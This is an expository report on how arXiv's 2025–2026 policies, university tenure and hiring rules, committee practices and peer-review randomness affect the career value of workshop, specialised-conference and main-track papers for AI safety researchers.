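In October 2025, arXiv tightened its rules for computer science. *Attention Authors*, its announcement, says that review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. Authors must supply proof, and acceptance at a workshop generally doesn't qualify. A reader quoted the relevant sentence in an online discussion started by dw64 (2025): workshop review "is not enough to have your review article or position paper accepted".

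The rule does not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, The Decoder reported. 404 Media corrected its first story, which had made the ban sound broader than it was. An author can still post a new interpretability experiment on arXiv before or after a workshop, or without one. arXiv said it was enforcing an old policy. It had never officially accepted reviews or position papers, but its volunteer moderators used to let good ones through. That changed when language models made such papers easy to produce and hundreds of reviews began to arrive each month.

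arXiv's general presumption against workshops is probably right more often than not, since workshops can accept up to 90% of submissions and reviewing is optional. The reader who quoted arXiv's sentence disagreed, arguing that experts in a niche often run workshops with better reviewing than large conferences now have. That may be true of some workshops, but arXiv's moderators would have to work out which ones, and a general presumption is easier to apply.

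In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, Antoniak (2026) tested the reasoning behind the rule by running two detection methods on recent arXiv papers. Machine-written text was more common among reviews than among other papers. But the other papers, which the rule doesn't cover, are so numerous that they included almost six times as many machine-written ones. Antoniak also found that the rule would affect some arXiv categories much more than others. Computers and Society, a natural category for work on AI governance, could lose half its papers.

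arXiv's rule makes the choice of venue matter more for safety researchers' position papers and surveys than for their experimental papers. For example, a researcher whose position paper argues that developers should let outsiders test their models can post it in arXiv's computer science section if SaTML accepts it, because it has then passed conference review. Researchers can't expect to post such a paper there if only a workshop has accepted it. Conference review also helps SaTML's "SoK" papers, which arXiv might otherwise reject as surveys. Authors who prefer a workshop can rely on its OpenReview page or try another archive. The Stanford Digital Repository, for instance, offers Stanford authors a permanent identifier for papers that arXiv now declines.

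Some workshop papers had trouble qualifying for arXiv even before 2025. Its *Policies for specific content types* exclude posters, proposals for future research, workshop summaries and "very short work", which might well include a two-page tiny paper.

arXiv has added further restrictions since. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence that they did not check a language model's output, such as references to papers that don't exist. After the ban, their new papers must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, 404 Media reported. arXiv's scientific director later described that second condition as applying in some cases, and typically ending after three such papers, according to CERN Courier (2026). He specified a journal or conference, so a workshop acceptance would probably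 not help an author regain free access.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person's submissions in every subject. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap after submissions doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Each person may make two submissions a month and have three active at a time, and rejected papers count towards the limits, as Avasthi (2026) explained in a critical response. The limits did not relax the 2025 rule on reviews and position papers.

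The limit could inconvenience a student who has several papers ready for the same August workshop deadline. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, and telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A student with co-authors can do the same, but one who works alone may have to wait a month.

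## What written hiring and tenure rules say

Many departments write down what they expect of tenure candidates. Written hiring rules are harder to find, but job applicants may see the tenure rules too. For example, Boston University's *Expectations for Successful Candidates for Tenure in Computer Science* (2022) is meant for applicants as well as professors nearing review.

Ten sets of hiring and tenure rules, from research universities, teaching colleges, information schools and a business school, differ widely in how they treat workshops, journals and citations. None mentions SaTML, AIES or FAccT, so a candidate with papers at these conferences has to fit those papers into categories that the department wrote with other conferences in mind.

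Rules can also differ within one university. UC San Diego's *Department Standards for Academic Advancement* links to separate standards for many departments, including computer science, philosophy and political science. If two professors from different departments there wrote a paper on AI governance together, it could count differently for each of them.

### Workshop papers

Only three of the ten sets of rules mention workshop papers. The *Computer Science Scholarship Guidelines* (2016) of Whitman College, a liberal arts college, cover them most carefully. Whitman warns that workshops "vary dramatically". Some are competitive conferences with archival proceedings, while others are working sessions with lighter review and perhaps no publication. Authors have to explain which kind theirs was.

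A safety workshop at NeurIPS falls in between, since it has reviewers but no proceedings. Whitman's closest category is probably non-archival conference activity, such as posters and demonstrations, which it values but considers "neither necessary nor sufficient" for tenure. Such work can show that a research programme is making progress before its peer-reviewed papers are published. Whitman especially values it when undergraduates are the main authors.

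Missouri State University's *Department Policy for Reappointment, Tenure, and Promotion* (2025), in force until July 2028, gives points for each publication. A paper in the proceedings of a good international workshop earns five points if the candidate is the main author or supervised the student who was, and a paper in the proceedings of a good international conference also earns five. Taken literally, this gives a paper at a workshop with formal proceedings as many points as a NeurIPS paper, but it doesn't cover papers at NeurIPS's own workshops, which have no formal proceedings.

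The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2020) is the most generous. Under these criteria, a workshop paper with enough citations can qualify as a "significant" publication, which may count double.

The other seven don't mention workshop papers, which doesn't necessarily exclude them. Boston University refers to "peer-reviewed venues", which arguably include a workshop with three reviewers per paper. But it singles out only top-tier conferences, and a committee would probably notice that a workshop isn't one. Sonoma State University's *Department of Computer Science RTP Criteria* (2024) requires a full paper in a journal or conference proceedings, so a non-archival workshop paper doesn't meet it. A workshop poster with a Sonoma State student as co-author would still help meet another requirement, to present at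 least two research projects done with students.

"Workshop" also has other meanings in some of these rules. Florida Polytechnic University's *CS Clarifications* (2022) uses it for sessions that a professor delivers at a professional meeting, like tutorials, and treats them as a sign of recognised expertise. The *Promotion and Tenure Guidelines* (2026) of the University of Washington's Foster School of Business refer to professors taking part in "departmental workshops", which appear to be research seminars. A business professor who sees "ICML workshop" on a CV might well think it means a talk.

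Boston University treats organising conferences and symposia as a significant sign of scholarly impact, but not as a substitute for publication. A candidate there who ran a safety workshop at NeurIPS would still need publications, even if the workshop had been chosen over four other proposals.

### Conferences and journals

The computer science departments all accept conference papers, but not all of them give these papers the same credit as journal articles. At Missouri State, an article in a good international journal earns ten points and a conference paper earns five. The department head can raise a conference paper's points in exceptional circumstances, such as when its impact, length and technical contribution match those of a full journal article, though a nine-page NeurIPS paper might be too short.

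Whitman considers conferences and journals comparable. It defines a competitive conference's acceptance rate for archival papers as "35% or lower", which FAccT and AIES both met in their latest figures. It values papers in other disciplines' venues equally if the work draws on the candidate's expertise in computer science. But it lists papers on ethical problems under work in related areas, which it values but does not require. An AIES paper that tests a model for bias should therefore count fully, while a purely philosophical one might count only as optional related work.

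Sonoma State hardly ranks venues. It requires one reputable peer-reviewed paper between hiring and tenure, and the venue need not be selective. Even the proceedings of a conference for undergraduates in the California State University system would qualify. A single SaTML, AIES or FAccT paper therefore meets the requirement just as a NeurIPS paper does.

Florida Polytechnic describes mainstream research as books, articles and conference papers associated with prestigious professional societies, and asks candidates to explain the value of each venue. This wording suits SaTML, AIES and FAccT, which all have the backing of such societies. It fits NeurIPS less well because NeurIPS does not. Computer scientists would not hold that against a NeurIPS paper, but some written rules fit machine learning only loosely.

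Information schools, which study how people and organisations use information, hire from several disciplines and ask candidates to explain more about their field and its venues. Under the University of Washington Information School's *Faculty Promotion Criteria & Guidelines* (2022), candidates say which field should judge them, which venues that field respects, and how their own publications compare. The school expects figures such as citation measures and conference acceptance rates. Acceptance rates are weak evidence of quality, but a FAccT author could point out that FAccT accepted a smaller share of papers than ICML in 2024.

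The University of Arizona's *Procedures and Criteria for Promotion and Tenure of Tenure-Track/Tenured Faculty* applies to another information school. It encourages faculty to publish in highly ranked journals, but says that in artificial intelligence, conference presentations may be as competitive as journal articles, or more so. It doesn't name any conferences, so candidates have to argue that theirs are that competitive.

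Each department at Foster has a list of "A journals", such as *Management Science* and the *Journal of Finance*, and faculty presume that an article in one of them contributes significantly to knowledge. The school also accepts papers in the proceedings of top computer science conferences, and gives NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AISTATS (a conference on AI and statistics) as examples. But it takes three to five of these papers to equal one article in an A journal. How many it takes depends on factors such as the number and order of authors, the citations and the conference's status.

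Foster's list of conferences is "not an exhaustive list", so a candidate could propose adding FAccT. Even if colleagues agreed, FAccT's status might push the exchange rate towards five. FAccT tells authors that computer scientists consider proceedings such as FAccT's as rigorous as journals. A candidate could quote this to a business school, but Foster's exchange rate suggests that Foster would not be persuaded.

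### Citations

Some written rules let citations make up for publishing at a workshop. At Colorado Springs, any paper counts as significant once other people have cited it 30 times. Under American University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines* (2023), the computer science department lists publications without peer review, including arXiv preprints, as scholarship and lets candidates use citations as evidence of their impact, without setting a threshold.

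American's list of unrefereed work also includes "conference presentations with published abstracts". A non-archival FAccT paper looks like one of these to outsiders, although reviewers have assessed the full paper. An author who chose the non-archival option so that a law review would still consider the paper should explain this in the dossier.

Boston University considers the publication record, citations, and experts' views of the work's long-term significance. Arizona counts citations as evidence of quality and lets unreviewed publications support a candidate's case. Neither university has a formula for weighing this evidence, so a much-cited workshop paper would need an external letter writer to vouch for it.

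The University of Washington Information School often judges senior scholars by citations but says that junior scholars most often show quality through the venues where they publish. This makes sense because a paper from the year before a tenure review has had little time to collect citations, but it also makes venue matter most for the people with the least secure jobs. A workshop paper from an assistant professor's first year could have several years of citations by the time of the review, while one from the fourth year would probably have few.

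Missouri State has no rule that converts citations into points. Whitman requires peer-reviewed publications and lets candidates use metrics to show the impact of work that was not peer-reviewed, but not to replace the required publications.

| Rules | Workshop papers | Ranking of venues | Can citations make up for a minor venue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University | not mentioned | top-tier conferences singled out | partly, with expert support |
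| American University | not mentioned | journals and conferences both primary | yes, even for preprints |
| University of Colorado Colorado Springs | can be "significant" | by citations to the venue | yes, from 30 outside citations |
| Missouri State University | five points if in proceedings | journals above conferences | no general rule |
| Whitman College | author explains the workshop | journals and conferences comparable | not in place of peer review |
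| Sonoma State University | not mentioned | any reputable full paper | no need |
| Florida Polytechnic University | not mentioned | candidate explains | no rule |
| University of Washington Information School | not mentioned | candidate explains | more for senior scholars |
| University of Arizona | not mentioned | journals first, with allowance for AI | as supporting evidence |
| Foster School of Business | not mentioned | A journals far above conferences | can improve the exchange rate |

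### A worked example

The Colorado Springs rules are specific enough to apply to a hypothetical candidate. They took effect in July 2020, and the department may have revised them since. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Reappointment, Promotion, and Tenure* (2024), which sets campus policy, still requires a candidate for tenure to be at least "meritorious" in every category and "excellent" in either teaching or research. Each department defines those terms.

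The computer science department asks for 15 refereed publications, at least three of them significant, for an excellent rating in research. A refereed paper is significant if it appears in a venue that has a Google Scholar h-index of at least 20 or ranks in the top 20 of its Google Scholar subcategory. Any paper with at least 30 citations by people other than its authors is also significant. Each significant paper after the third counts as two.

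Suppose a safety researcher has four main-track papers, three papers at specialised conferences that pass the h-index test, and eight non-archival workshop papers, one of which has 90 outside citations. The seven archival papers are all significant, so they count as 3 + (4 × 2) = 11, which leaves the candidate four short of the requirement.

Whether the workshop papers fill the gap depends on how the committee reads the rules. Refereed papers need several formal reviews "before acceptance and publication", and a strict reader would say that a non-archival paper was never published and so doesn't count. A generous reader could point out that the definition of a significant publication names workshop papers, and that its second route is open to "any paper". The department also recognises "web-only publications" as part of computer science, and a PDF on OpenReview is arguably one.

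On the generous reading, the cited workshop paper is significant and adds 2, for a total of 13. Under the rules, a paper with more citations "may" also count for more, with every 30 outside citations worth one additional ordinary paper. If the first 30 of its 90 citations make the paper significant, the other 60 add 2 more, for a total of exactly 15. Applying the bonus to all 90 could bring the total to 16. But the word "may" lets the committee decide whether to give the bonus, and it isn't clear that an additional paper counts as refereed.

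A still more generous committee would accept the other seven workshop papers as ordinary refereed publications if each had several written reviews. The candidate must put the reviews in the dossier, so a paper would not qualify if its workshop checked only whether papers were on topic.

| How the committee reads the rules | Archival papers | Cited workshop paper | Other workshop papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
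| Non-archival papers never count | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| The cited paper is significant, with no bonus | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| The cited paper also earns a bonus | 11 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| All reviewed workshop papers count | 11 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The same eight workshop papers can therefore count as zero papers or as 11, so the candidate would do better not to depend on them. Two more archival papers at venues that pass the test would bring the total to 15 however the committee reads the rules. A single main-track paper with 150 outside citations would also bring it to 15 if the committee allows the bonus, which isn't limited to workshop papers.

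The department gives equal weight to papers from any venue that passes the h-index test, including NeurIPS and FAccT. An author considering only these rules should therefore submit wherever acceptance is more likely. External letter writers might still give authors a reason to prefer a main track for its prestige.

The research standard also requires that the candidate or one of the candidate's students be first author on at least five of the refereed papers. The candidate must be responsible for at least $300,000 of outside funding and have won one competitive grant as its leader, with a share of at least $150,000. The external letters must be positive overall. Papers can replace some of the required funding if citation figures and several letters support the claim that they transformed the field.

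The candidate could still get tenure with a count below 15. The lower rating of meritorious requires 10 papers, including two significant ones, and each significant paper after the second counts as two. The seven archival papers alone would count as 12. With good letters and either $150,000 in funding or one significant grant, the candidate would be rated meritorious in research and could get tenure through excellent teaching.

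The criteria for the next promotion, to full professor, do not include venue. The department asks for 1,000 citations to papers with the candidate or a student they advised as first author, along with funding and doctoral graduates. The workshop paper's 90 citations count toward that total like any others.

### Whether the specialised conferences pass the test

The example assumed that all three specialised conferences have an h-index of at least 20. The department presumably means Google Scholar's h5-index, which covers papers a venue published in the last five complete calendar years. A score of 20 means that 20 of those papers have at least 20 citations each, which is low for a large conference. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists scores of 124 for KDD, a data mining conference, and 65 for the British Machine Vision Conference.

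AIES and FAccT very likely pass, because they accept so many papers. AIES accepted 474 from 2020 to 2024, the years that Google Scholar's July 2025 figures cover, and would pass if about 20 of them, or one in 24, had at least 20 citations each. FAccT accepted about 175 papers in 2024 alone.

It is doubtful that SaTML qualifies, because it held only two meetings in those years and the second produced 34 papers. If the first was about the same size, nearly a third of the papers from the two meetings would need 20 citations by July 2025. The department also tells candidates to record a venue's score in the year when they submit or publish a paper, so a better score later would not help a paper from SaTML's first meeting in 2023. The conference had no record then, so only the paper's own citations could make it significant.

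This could change the outcome. If one of the three specialised papers was at SaTML and didn't count as significant, the archival total would fall from 11 to 10, and the generous total from 15 to 14. A rule that looks neutral between venues disadvantages a new conference in its first few years, when it most needs good papers.

### The same record at other universities

At Missouri State, the department requires candidates to have 80 points in total, including at least 40 from publications, 20 from grants and 15 from supervising students. The seven archival papers would earn 35 points if the candidate did the research there and was the main author of each paper or supervised the student who was. The workshop paper's 90 citations would earn no points, but one more conference paper or one journal article would be enough to reach the publication minimum.

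At Foster, the four main-track papers would count as between 0.8 and 1.3 articles in an A journal, or between 1.4 and 2.3 if the three specialised papers were included. Foster sets no minimum number of articles and says that quality matters more than quantity, but a candidate with seven conference papers and no journal articles would have a thin record there. At Sonoma State, any one of the seven would meet the requirement for a peer-reviewed publication.

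No single publication plan satisfies all of these rules. For a safety researcher who doesn't yet know where they will work, main-track conference papers are the safest choice, because every computing department accepts them and even Foster names the conferences. For someone who might apply to business schools, a journal article is worth several main-track papers.

### National advice and rankings

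The Computing Research Association's 2025 guidance advises departments to rely less on formulas and calls venue quality "useful, but not definitive" as a sign of a paper's impact. Amato and colleagues let evaluators presume that a paper in a demanding venue is significant. They also worry that unreviewed preprints and papers in dubious venues can add up to a record that only seems impressive.

Two of their recommendations apply directly to safety papers. They note that a preprint can collect more citations and downloads than the later peer-reviewed version, and they ask authors and reviewers to link the two. If a candidate's workshop paper later reached a main track, linking the versions would let the dossier credit the workshop paper's influence to the published one. They also recommend that departments document how they will apply the standards of an interdisciplinary candidate's own field,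 for instance in the chair's letter. A chair could use that letter to explain why someone who studies AI governance publishes at FAccT.

Departments do not have to follow this guidance. Colorado Springs expects to put the association's 1999 memo in every tenure folder in computing, but it still uses a count of 15 publications. Sonoma State endorses the view that publication counts are not adequate measures of research value, and its own rule of one paper is consistent with that view.

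Rankings give departments a reason to care about particular venues. The website *Computer Science Rankings* (CSRankings) ranks institutions by their professors' publications at selective conferences. Its machine learning list covers NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and KDD, but not SaTML, AIES or FAccT. Its security list has four conferences, including IEEE S&P and NDSS, and also omits SaTML. A SaTML paper therefore does not improve a department's ranking in either area.

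CSRankings ranks institutions, and nobody has to use it to judge a candidate, but its choice of conferences also appears in departments' own lists. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, which lists acceptable venues for data science and high-performance computing, puts an asterisk next to the conferences that CSRankings includes. The department says that the order of its list implies no ranking, though committee members may still notice the asterisks.

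### Rules and votes

Professors decide tenure cases by voting, and the rules give them considerable discretion. Colorado Springs calls its criteria "sufficient but not necessary", so a committee can rate a candidate excellent with 14 papers if the letters are strong or the funding exceeds the requirement. Foster describes its criteria as guidelines and adds that in rare cases even an article in an A journal might deserve little or no weight, if colleagues think it poor or unimportant.

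The counts and points also come from a particular set of institutions. Boston University gives neither, and other research universities where many safety researchers would like to work may also prefer to keep their discretion. In such departments, the written rules give little guidance on how a FAccT paper compares with an ICML paper, so the comparison depends on the opinions of the voters and letter writers.

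Those opinions mostly stay private, and even the candidate may never learn whether the workshop papers helped. At Foster, the department chair sends each candidate a summary of the discussion and the recommendation, but removes colleagues' names and may leave out the vote count.

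## What committee members say and what CVs show

A few professors have publicly described how they read applications, mostly on blogs and advice pages. They disagree about how much committees rely on counting papers. Only one discusses workshop papers directly, and none mentions SaTML, AIES or FAccT.

### Choosing whom to interview

Welsh (2012), a computer scientist who sat on Harvard's hiring committee in 2008, told applicants in *How to get a faculty job, Part 1b* that workshops count "maybe a little, but a lot less than real conferences". He expected a serious candidate to have at least five or six papers at major conferences, ideally as first author.

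Several experienced recruiters objected in the comments under his post. One, a UC San Diego professor who had recruited for more than a dozen years, estimated that up to half of interviewees are chosen because someone in the department already knows their work and argues for them. The professor put those chosen for their strong letters at another third, which leaves about a sixth who depend mainly on their publication list. The professor had seen candidates with eight or more papers at top conferences do badly because their work excited nobody, and others with short lists do very well.

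Welsh agreed that quality came first, but after years of watching who got offers, he still thought publications mattered a lot. He suspected that most committees would not take seriously a candidate with only one or two papers. Both accounts could be true of the same committee, since an advocate can get a file read but others can still object to a thin record.

If the San Diego professor is right, a safety workshop could lead to an interview even if the paper adds nothing to the CV. An industry researcher in the same discussion recommends students to colleagues after hearing them give a clear talk at a conference and discuss their work well. Students could do the same at a workshop.

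Advocates tend to come from the candidate's own research community. In Princeton University's *Advice for Landing a Faculty Position*, Jennifer Rexford tells students to publish mostly at one set of related conferences, because professors from that community can later argue for hiring them. SaTML papers could help a candidate in this way if the department already has people who study attacks on machine learning, but otherwise the candidate may have no obvious advocate. Recommendation letters can partly make up for this. Claire Le Goues, who has chaired searches at Carnegie Mellon, stresses their importance in CS Guides' *Preparing Your Application*.

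Most of these recruiters work at strong departments, and they may overestimate how carefully their colleagues read. Another commenter on Welsh's post had attended a meeting on publication culture in computing, where participants heard about departments in which an assistant counts each applicant's top-tier papers and the committee reads only the CVs with the most. Almost everyone at the meeting said their own department would never do that.

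### Short lists and long lists

Members of the same committee may read a CV differently. In *Notes on running a more humane academic job search*, Lee draws on her experience of search committees as a professor at MIT. She has heard of members who look only at the CV and reject anyone with fewer than five publications. Others read the research statement closely but ignore the letters, because every letter is full of praise.

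The five-publication rule is cruder than Welsh's minimum, which counted only papers at major conferences. A candidate with three main-track papers and four workshop papers would fall short of Welsh's minimum but satisfy the five-publication rule if the reader counted workshop papers as publications.

Listing all seven papers together might therefore help with a hurried reader, but it could annoy a careful one. In Daily Nous' *CV Do's and Don'ts* (2026), one philosopher warned that putting academic publications and popular writing under the same heading can make candidates look as if they are inflating their scholarly record or don't understand the difference. The same commenter would accept academic work without peer review under "publications" if the candidate labelled it clearly. A search committee member complained about students who listed papers still under review as publications to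 hide that they had none. Including workshop papers is less misleading, because most have had some review. Putting them under a separate heading avoids the suspicion of padding, but a reader who only counts publications may then give the candidate less credit.

A long publication list doesn't necessarily impress a committee. Welsh remembered a candidate who had twice as many papers as anyone else Harvard interviewed, but the committee considered the work weaker and more scattered. The candidate still got an interview, so the long list may have helped in the first screening.

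*Mentoring Conferences Journals*, advice from the University of Notre Dame, cites a study of computer science in which none of the ten most prolific authors were among the ten with the highest h-index. This finding is a reason not to equate the number of papers with influence, but it covers only the most extreme careers in the field, so it is weak evidence about a candidate with 15 papers.

### Surveys of faculty opinion

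*Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of a much larger group, 3,510 tenured and tenure-track professors in the United States, including 219 computer scientists. Respondents first answered the question "In your field, what's a top venue you'd like to publish in?" They then picked other venues where they would like to publish and chose between pairs of them.

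Computer scientists agreed less than professors in almost any other field, and economists agreed most.

| Measure | Computer science | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between one respondent's chosen venues and those of others in the field | 8% | 44% |
| Agreement between a respondent's top five venues and the field's | 16.4% | 71.3% |
| Choices between two venues that the field's ranking predicts correctly (guessing gives 50%) | 66.5% | 79.2% |
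| Respondents who named the field's most popular top venue | 3.6% | 41.9% |

Computer scientists in the survey most often chose POPL, a conference on programming languages, as a top venue. USENIX's security conference was among the next four, but NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR were not. This doesn't show that the three lack prestige, because only about 3% of those invited completed the survey and machine learning researchers may have split their votes among the three. A database error also limited the venues that some respondents could name.

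Much of the disagreement probably reflects the breadth of computer science, since someone who designs programming languages has little reason to want a NeurIPS paper. Professors within machine learning may agree far more. The survey also asked professors where they wanted to publish, and they may judge other people's papers differently. But hiring committees also include people from several areas, and Van Buskirk and colleagues warn that evaluators from outside a candidate's subfield may apply their own preferences without realising it.

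The researchers found no evidence that preferences vary with academic rank, and suggest that people form them during their training. If so, many of the people who vote on tenure formed theirs before FAccT or AIES existed, because they finished their doctorates before 2018.

Professors may also misjudge one another. Langin's *For academics, what matters more* describes a survey across all fields in which professors said they cared most about whether the right people read a journal, but thought their colleagues cared more about its prestige. A committee of such professors could favour main-track papers because each member expects the others to, even if few of them feel strongly about it.

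A paper's subject can also affect opinions. Kleinberg and Marsh (2025), in *Where the Women Are*, showed computer science professors descriptions of fictional colleagues who did applied or theoretical research. The 100 respondents, all from highly ranked departments, thought the applied researchers were less likely to publish in prestigious venues or get tenure. Yet they rated the two kinds of research as equally important, according to WIA Report's *Advancing Applied Research Opportunities Could Address the Gender Gap in Computer Science* (2025).

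Many safety papers are applied work, such as tests of how well a commercial model resists attack, so their authors may meet the same attitude wherever they publish. But the survey wasn't about safety, and someone who predicts that a colleague will struggle won't necessarily vote against them.

### Differences between fields and countries

Welsh said that journals barely matter in computer science, apart from a few such as *Science* and *Nature*. A commenter replied that in machine learning, a paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* was worth much more than one at ICML or NeurIPS. The same commenter had often heard hiring committees discuss author order for machine learning candidates, but professors from Berkeley and UC San Diego could not remember it coming up. These remarks are more than a decade old, and the preference for the journal in particular may have faded.

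People outside the field sometimes rely on external letters to judge whether conference papers count as much as journal articles. These letters are normally confidential, but a programming languages researcher at Wellesley College posted tenure materials online and reported that all five reviewers wrote that conference papers matter at least as much. The candidate had made the same argument in the tenure statement, which may have prompted the reviewers' comments. Letter writers could presumably make the same case for SaTML or FAccT if they think well of the venue.

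Accounts from information schools are scarcer, though these schools ask candidates in their written rules to explain their venues. The closest account is Lee's comparison of computer science with the humanities and social sciences. She says computer science departments recruit broadly and expect fairly standard applications, while departments in the other fields advertise very specific posts and expect tailored materials. An AI ethics researcher applying to both may therefore have to present the same FAccT papers in two ways.

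Jan Peters's research group at TU Darmstadt offers the widest comparison between countries, in TU Darmstadt's *Symptoms of Success ... or of Achievement*:

- The top ten American universities barely look at publication numbers and trust the letters, while others may tell candidates what numbers they expect.
- Some German universities decide largely by counting.
- British departments choose candidates who will do well in the national research assessment, so one paper in a high-impact medical journal can put someone at the top of the list.
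- French institutions often count only journal papers when they hire.
- Canadian ones often disregard conference papers in tenure decisions.

These are one group's impressions, told partly as jokes, and the guide still uses the name "NIPS", which NeurIPS dropped in 2018. If the French claim is still true anywhere, neither a NeurIPS paper nor a workshop poster helps a candidate there. The claim about Canada can't hold for every kind of post, because CleverHans Lab, Papernot's group at the University of Toronto, requires postdoc applicants to have published at top security or machine learning conferences.

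The Darmstadt guide also warns that only a researcher's first few papers at a leading conference bring a large boost, and that the benefit soon shrinks if the conference is outside the researcher's own community. A safety researcher with several main-track papers might gain more from becoming known at a specialised conference than from publishing another main-track paper.

### Doctoral admissions

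Applicants for a doctorate often have to convince one prospective supervisor, who works on similar problems and can judge a workshop paper by reading it. Some supervisors still use publications as a shortcut. In *Throwback Thursday*, Raffel (2026) describes his first year on a graduate admissions committee at the University of North Carolina, when many applicants already had several papers at top venues. He understood the temptation to choose them, since they might start publishing soon after they arrived. But he considers paper acceptance too random to rely on, and has taken on students with no first-author publications. He wrote this in 2021 and still mostly agreed with it when he posted it in February 2026.

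In UC San Diego's *Advice to Prospective Students*, a professor says that applicants with a master's degree almost need one or two papers in the venues where the lab publishes, while undergraduates applying in machine learning need relevant project experience, which may be unpublished. A machine learning professor at the University of Oregon considers publications alongside grades, research experience, the applicant's statement and letters.

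None of these professors explains how they treat workshop papers. For an undergraduate, a safety workshop paper is good evidence of project experience, and it gives a referee something specific to praise. It would probably be less help to someone with a master's degree who applies to the San Diego lab, unless the lab publishes at the same workshop.

Expectations rise quickly after the doctorate. Papernot's lab has no publication requirement for doctoral applicants, and it tells Toronto undergraduates who want to join that prior experience "isn't necessary", though it is a big plus. The lab does have a publication requirement for postdocs, but it names no conferences, so it isn't certain that SaTML papers count. Papernot co-founded SaTML, however, so he is unlikely to dismiss them.

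A student with only workshop papers can therefore make a reasonable doctoral application and then has several years to publish elsewhere. A tenure-track applicant with the same record would need unusually strong letters or an advocate in the department, and might still fail to meet Welsh's minimum.

### What CVs could show

CVs would be a useful check on what committee members say about themselves. The comparison would count the main-track, specialised-conference, journal and workshop papers that people appointed since 2024 to faculty posts in AI safety, trustworthy machine learning or AI ethics had when they were hired. Many professors post their CVs, but this report does not include such a count, so we don't know the usual mix of papers or how many people list workshop papers separately.

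Even a careful count of the papers on successful candidates' CVs would reveal little about how much a venue helps a career, because it would leave out the rejected applicants. The University of Michigan's computer science division received 591 faculty applications in 2023–24 and invited 38 applicants to interview, according to CS Guides' *Miscellaneous*. The count would omit at least the 553 who were not interviewed. If the people hired had four workshop papers each, those papers may not have helped them, because the rejected applicants might have had four each as well.

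Strong researchers also tend to publish in many venues. A talented student with a well-connected supervisor may have NeurIPS papers, workshop papers and enthusiastic recommendation letters, but only the letters aren't public. If the student was hired because of the letters, someone reading the CV could wrongly conclude that the papers were the reason.

Some hiring decisions have little to do with a candidate's record. In *The Academic Job Search*, rohany reports learning on a hiring committee that departments turn down excellent people because they are hiring in only one area or have already settled on someone else. A safety researcher with an ordinary record may get a job because a department wants to start a safety group that year.

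CVs can also undercount workshop papers, especially for the most successful researchers, who may delete the workshop version of a paper once a main track accepts it. A current CV also includes papers that conferences accepted after the hiring decision. A researcher would need the CV that the candidate submitted, or at least an archived copy from the same months, to reconstruct what the committee saw.

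CVs are better for testing absolute claims, such as that nobody gets a faculty job in AI safety without main-track papers. One recent appointee with no such papers would disprove that, though the person might have been exceptional in some other way.

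## What one accepted main-track paper does for a career

CVs can't separate the effect of a paper from its author's talent and connections. A better test would compare similar researchers whose papers were accepted or rejected in decisions where luck played a large part. The large machine learning conferences make many such decisions.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed people who submitted to ICLR for the first time. Those with an accepted paper became more likely to move to a large technology firm. Among students and postdocs, acceptance also helped women, but not men, get tenure-track posts.

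### How much luck decides acceptance

When Cortes and Lawrence chaired NeurIPS in 2014, they picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale when they chaired the conference in 2021, without telling the committees that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. They describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

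| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |

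The committees did better than chance, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the 2014 figure at 38% to 62%. Miserocchi and colleagues quote the figure as 60%, which is higher than the original counts give. The committees agreed more often about rejections. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other.

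Beygelzimer and colleagues later took papers on which the two committees had disagreed and showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses and stood by their own committee's decision in another 45%.

Luck matters most on a short CV. Suppose two equally good students each submit three papers, and each paper has an even chance of acceptance. Each student has a one in eight chance of having no papers accepted and a one in eight chance of having all three accepted. For this reason, Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging early-career researchers by their number of top-tier papers. Selection for a talk or "spotlight" is even less reliable than acceptance. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

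Nobody seems to have run this experiment at ICLR. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used ICLR's public scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees, and estimated that they would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat overstated how consistent reviewing was, so the true disagreement rate at ICLR may be higher.

Even among borderline papers, acceptance depends heavily on review scores. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined ICLR papers with average scores near the acceptance threshold. The chance of acceptance rose from about 12% at the bottom of this range to 86% at the top. A fair comparison of careers therefore has to match authors on their papers' scores and treat only the remaining variation in acceptance as luck.

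### How the study compares authors

ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Miserocchi and colleagues matched authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 with the job histories on their online professional profiles. They left out anyone who already worked at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft in the year before the conference.

The researchers describe a sample of about 18,000 authors, a third of them with accepted papers. But their main estimates cover only 5,666 people, based on 50,994 yearly observations, nine per person, from five years before the conference to three years after. The 18,000 may include authors who first submitted after 2020, too recently for the researchers to follow them for three years.

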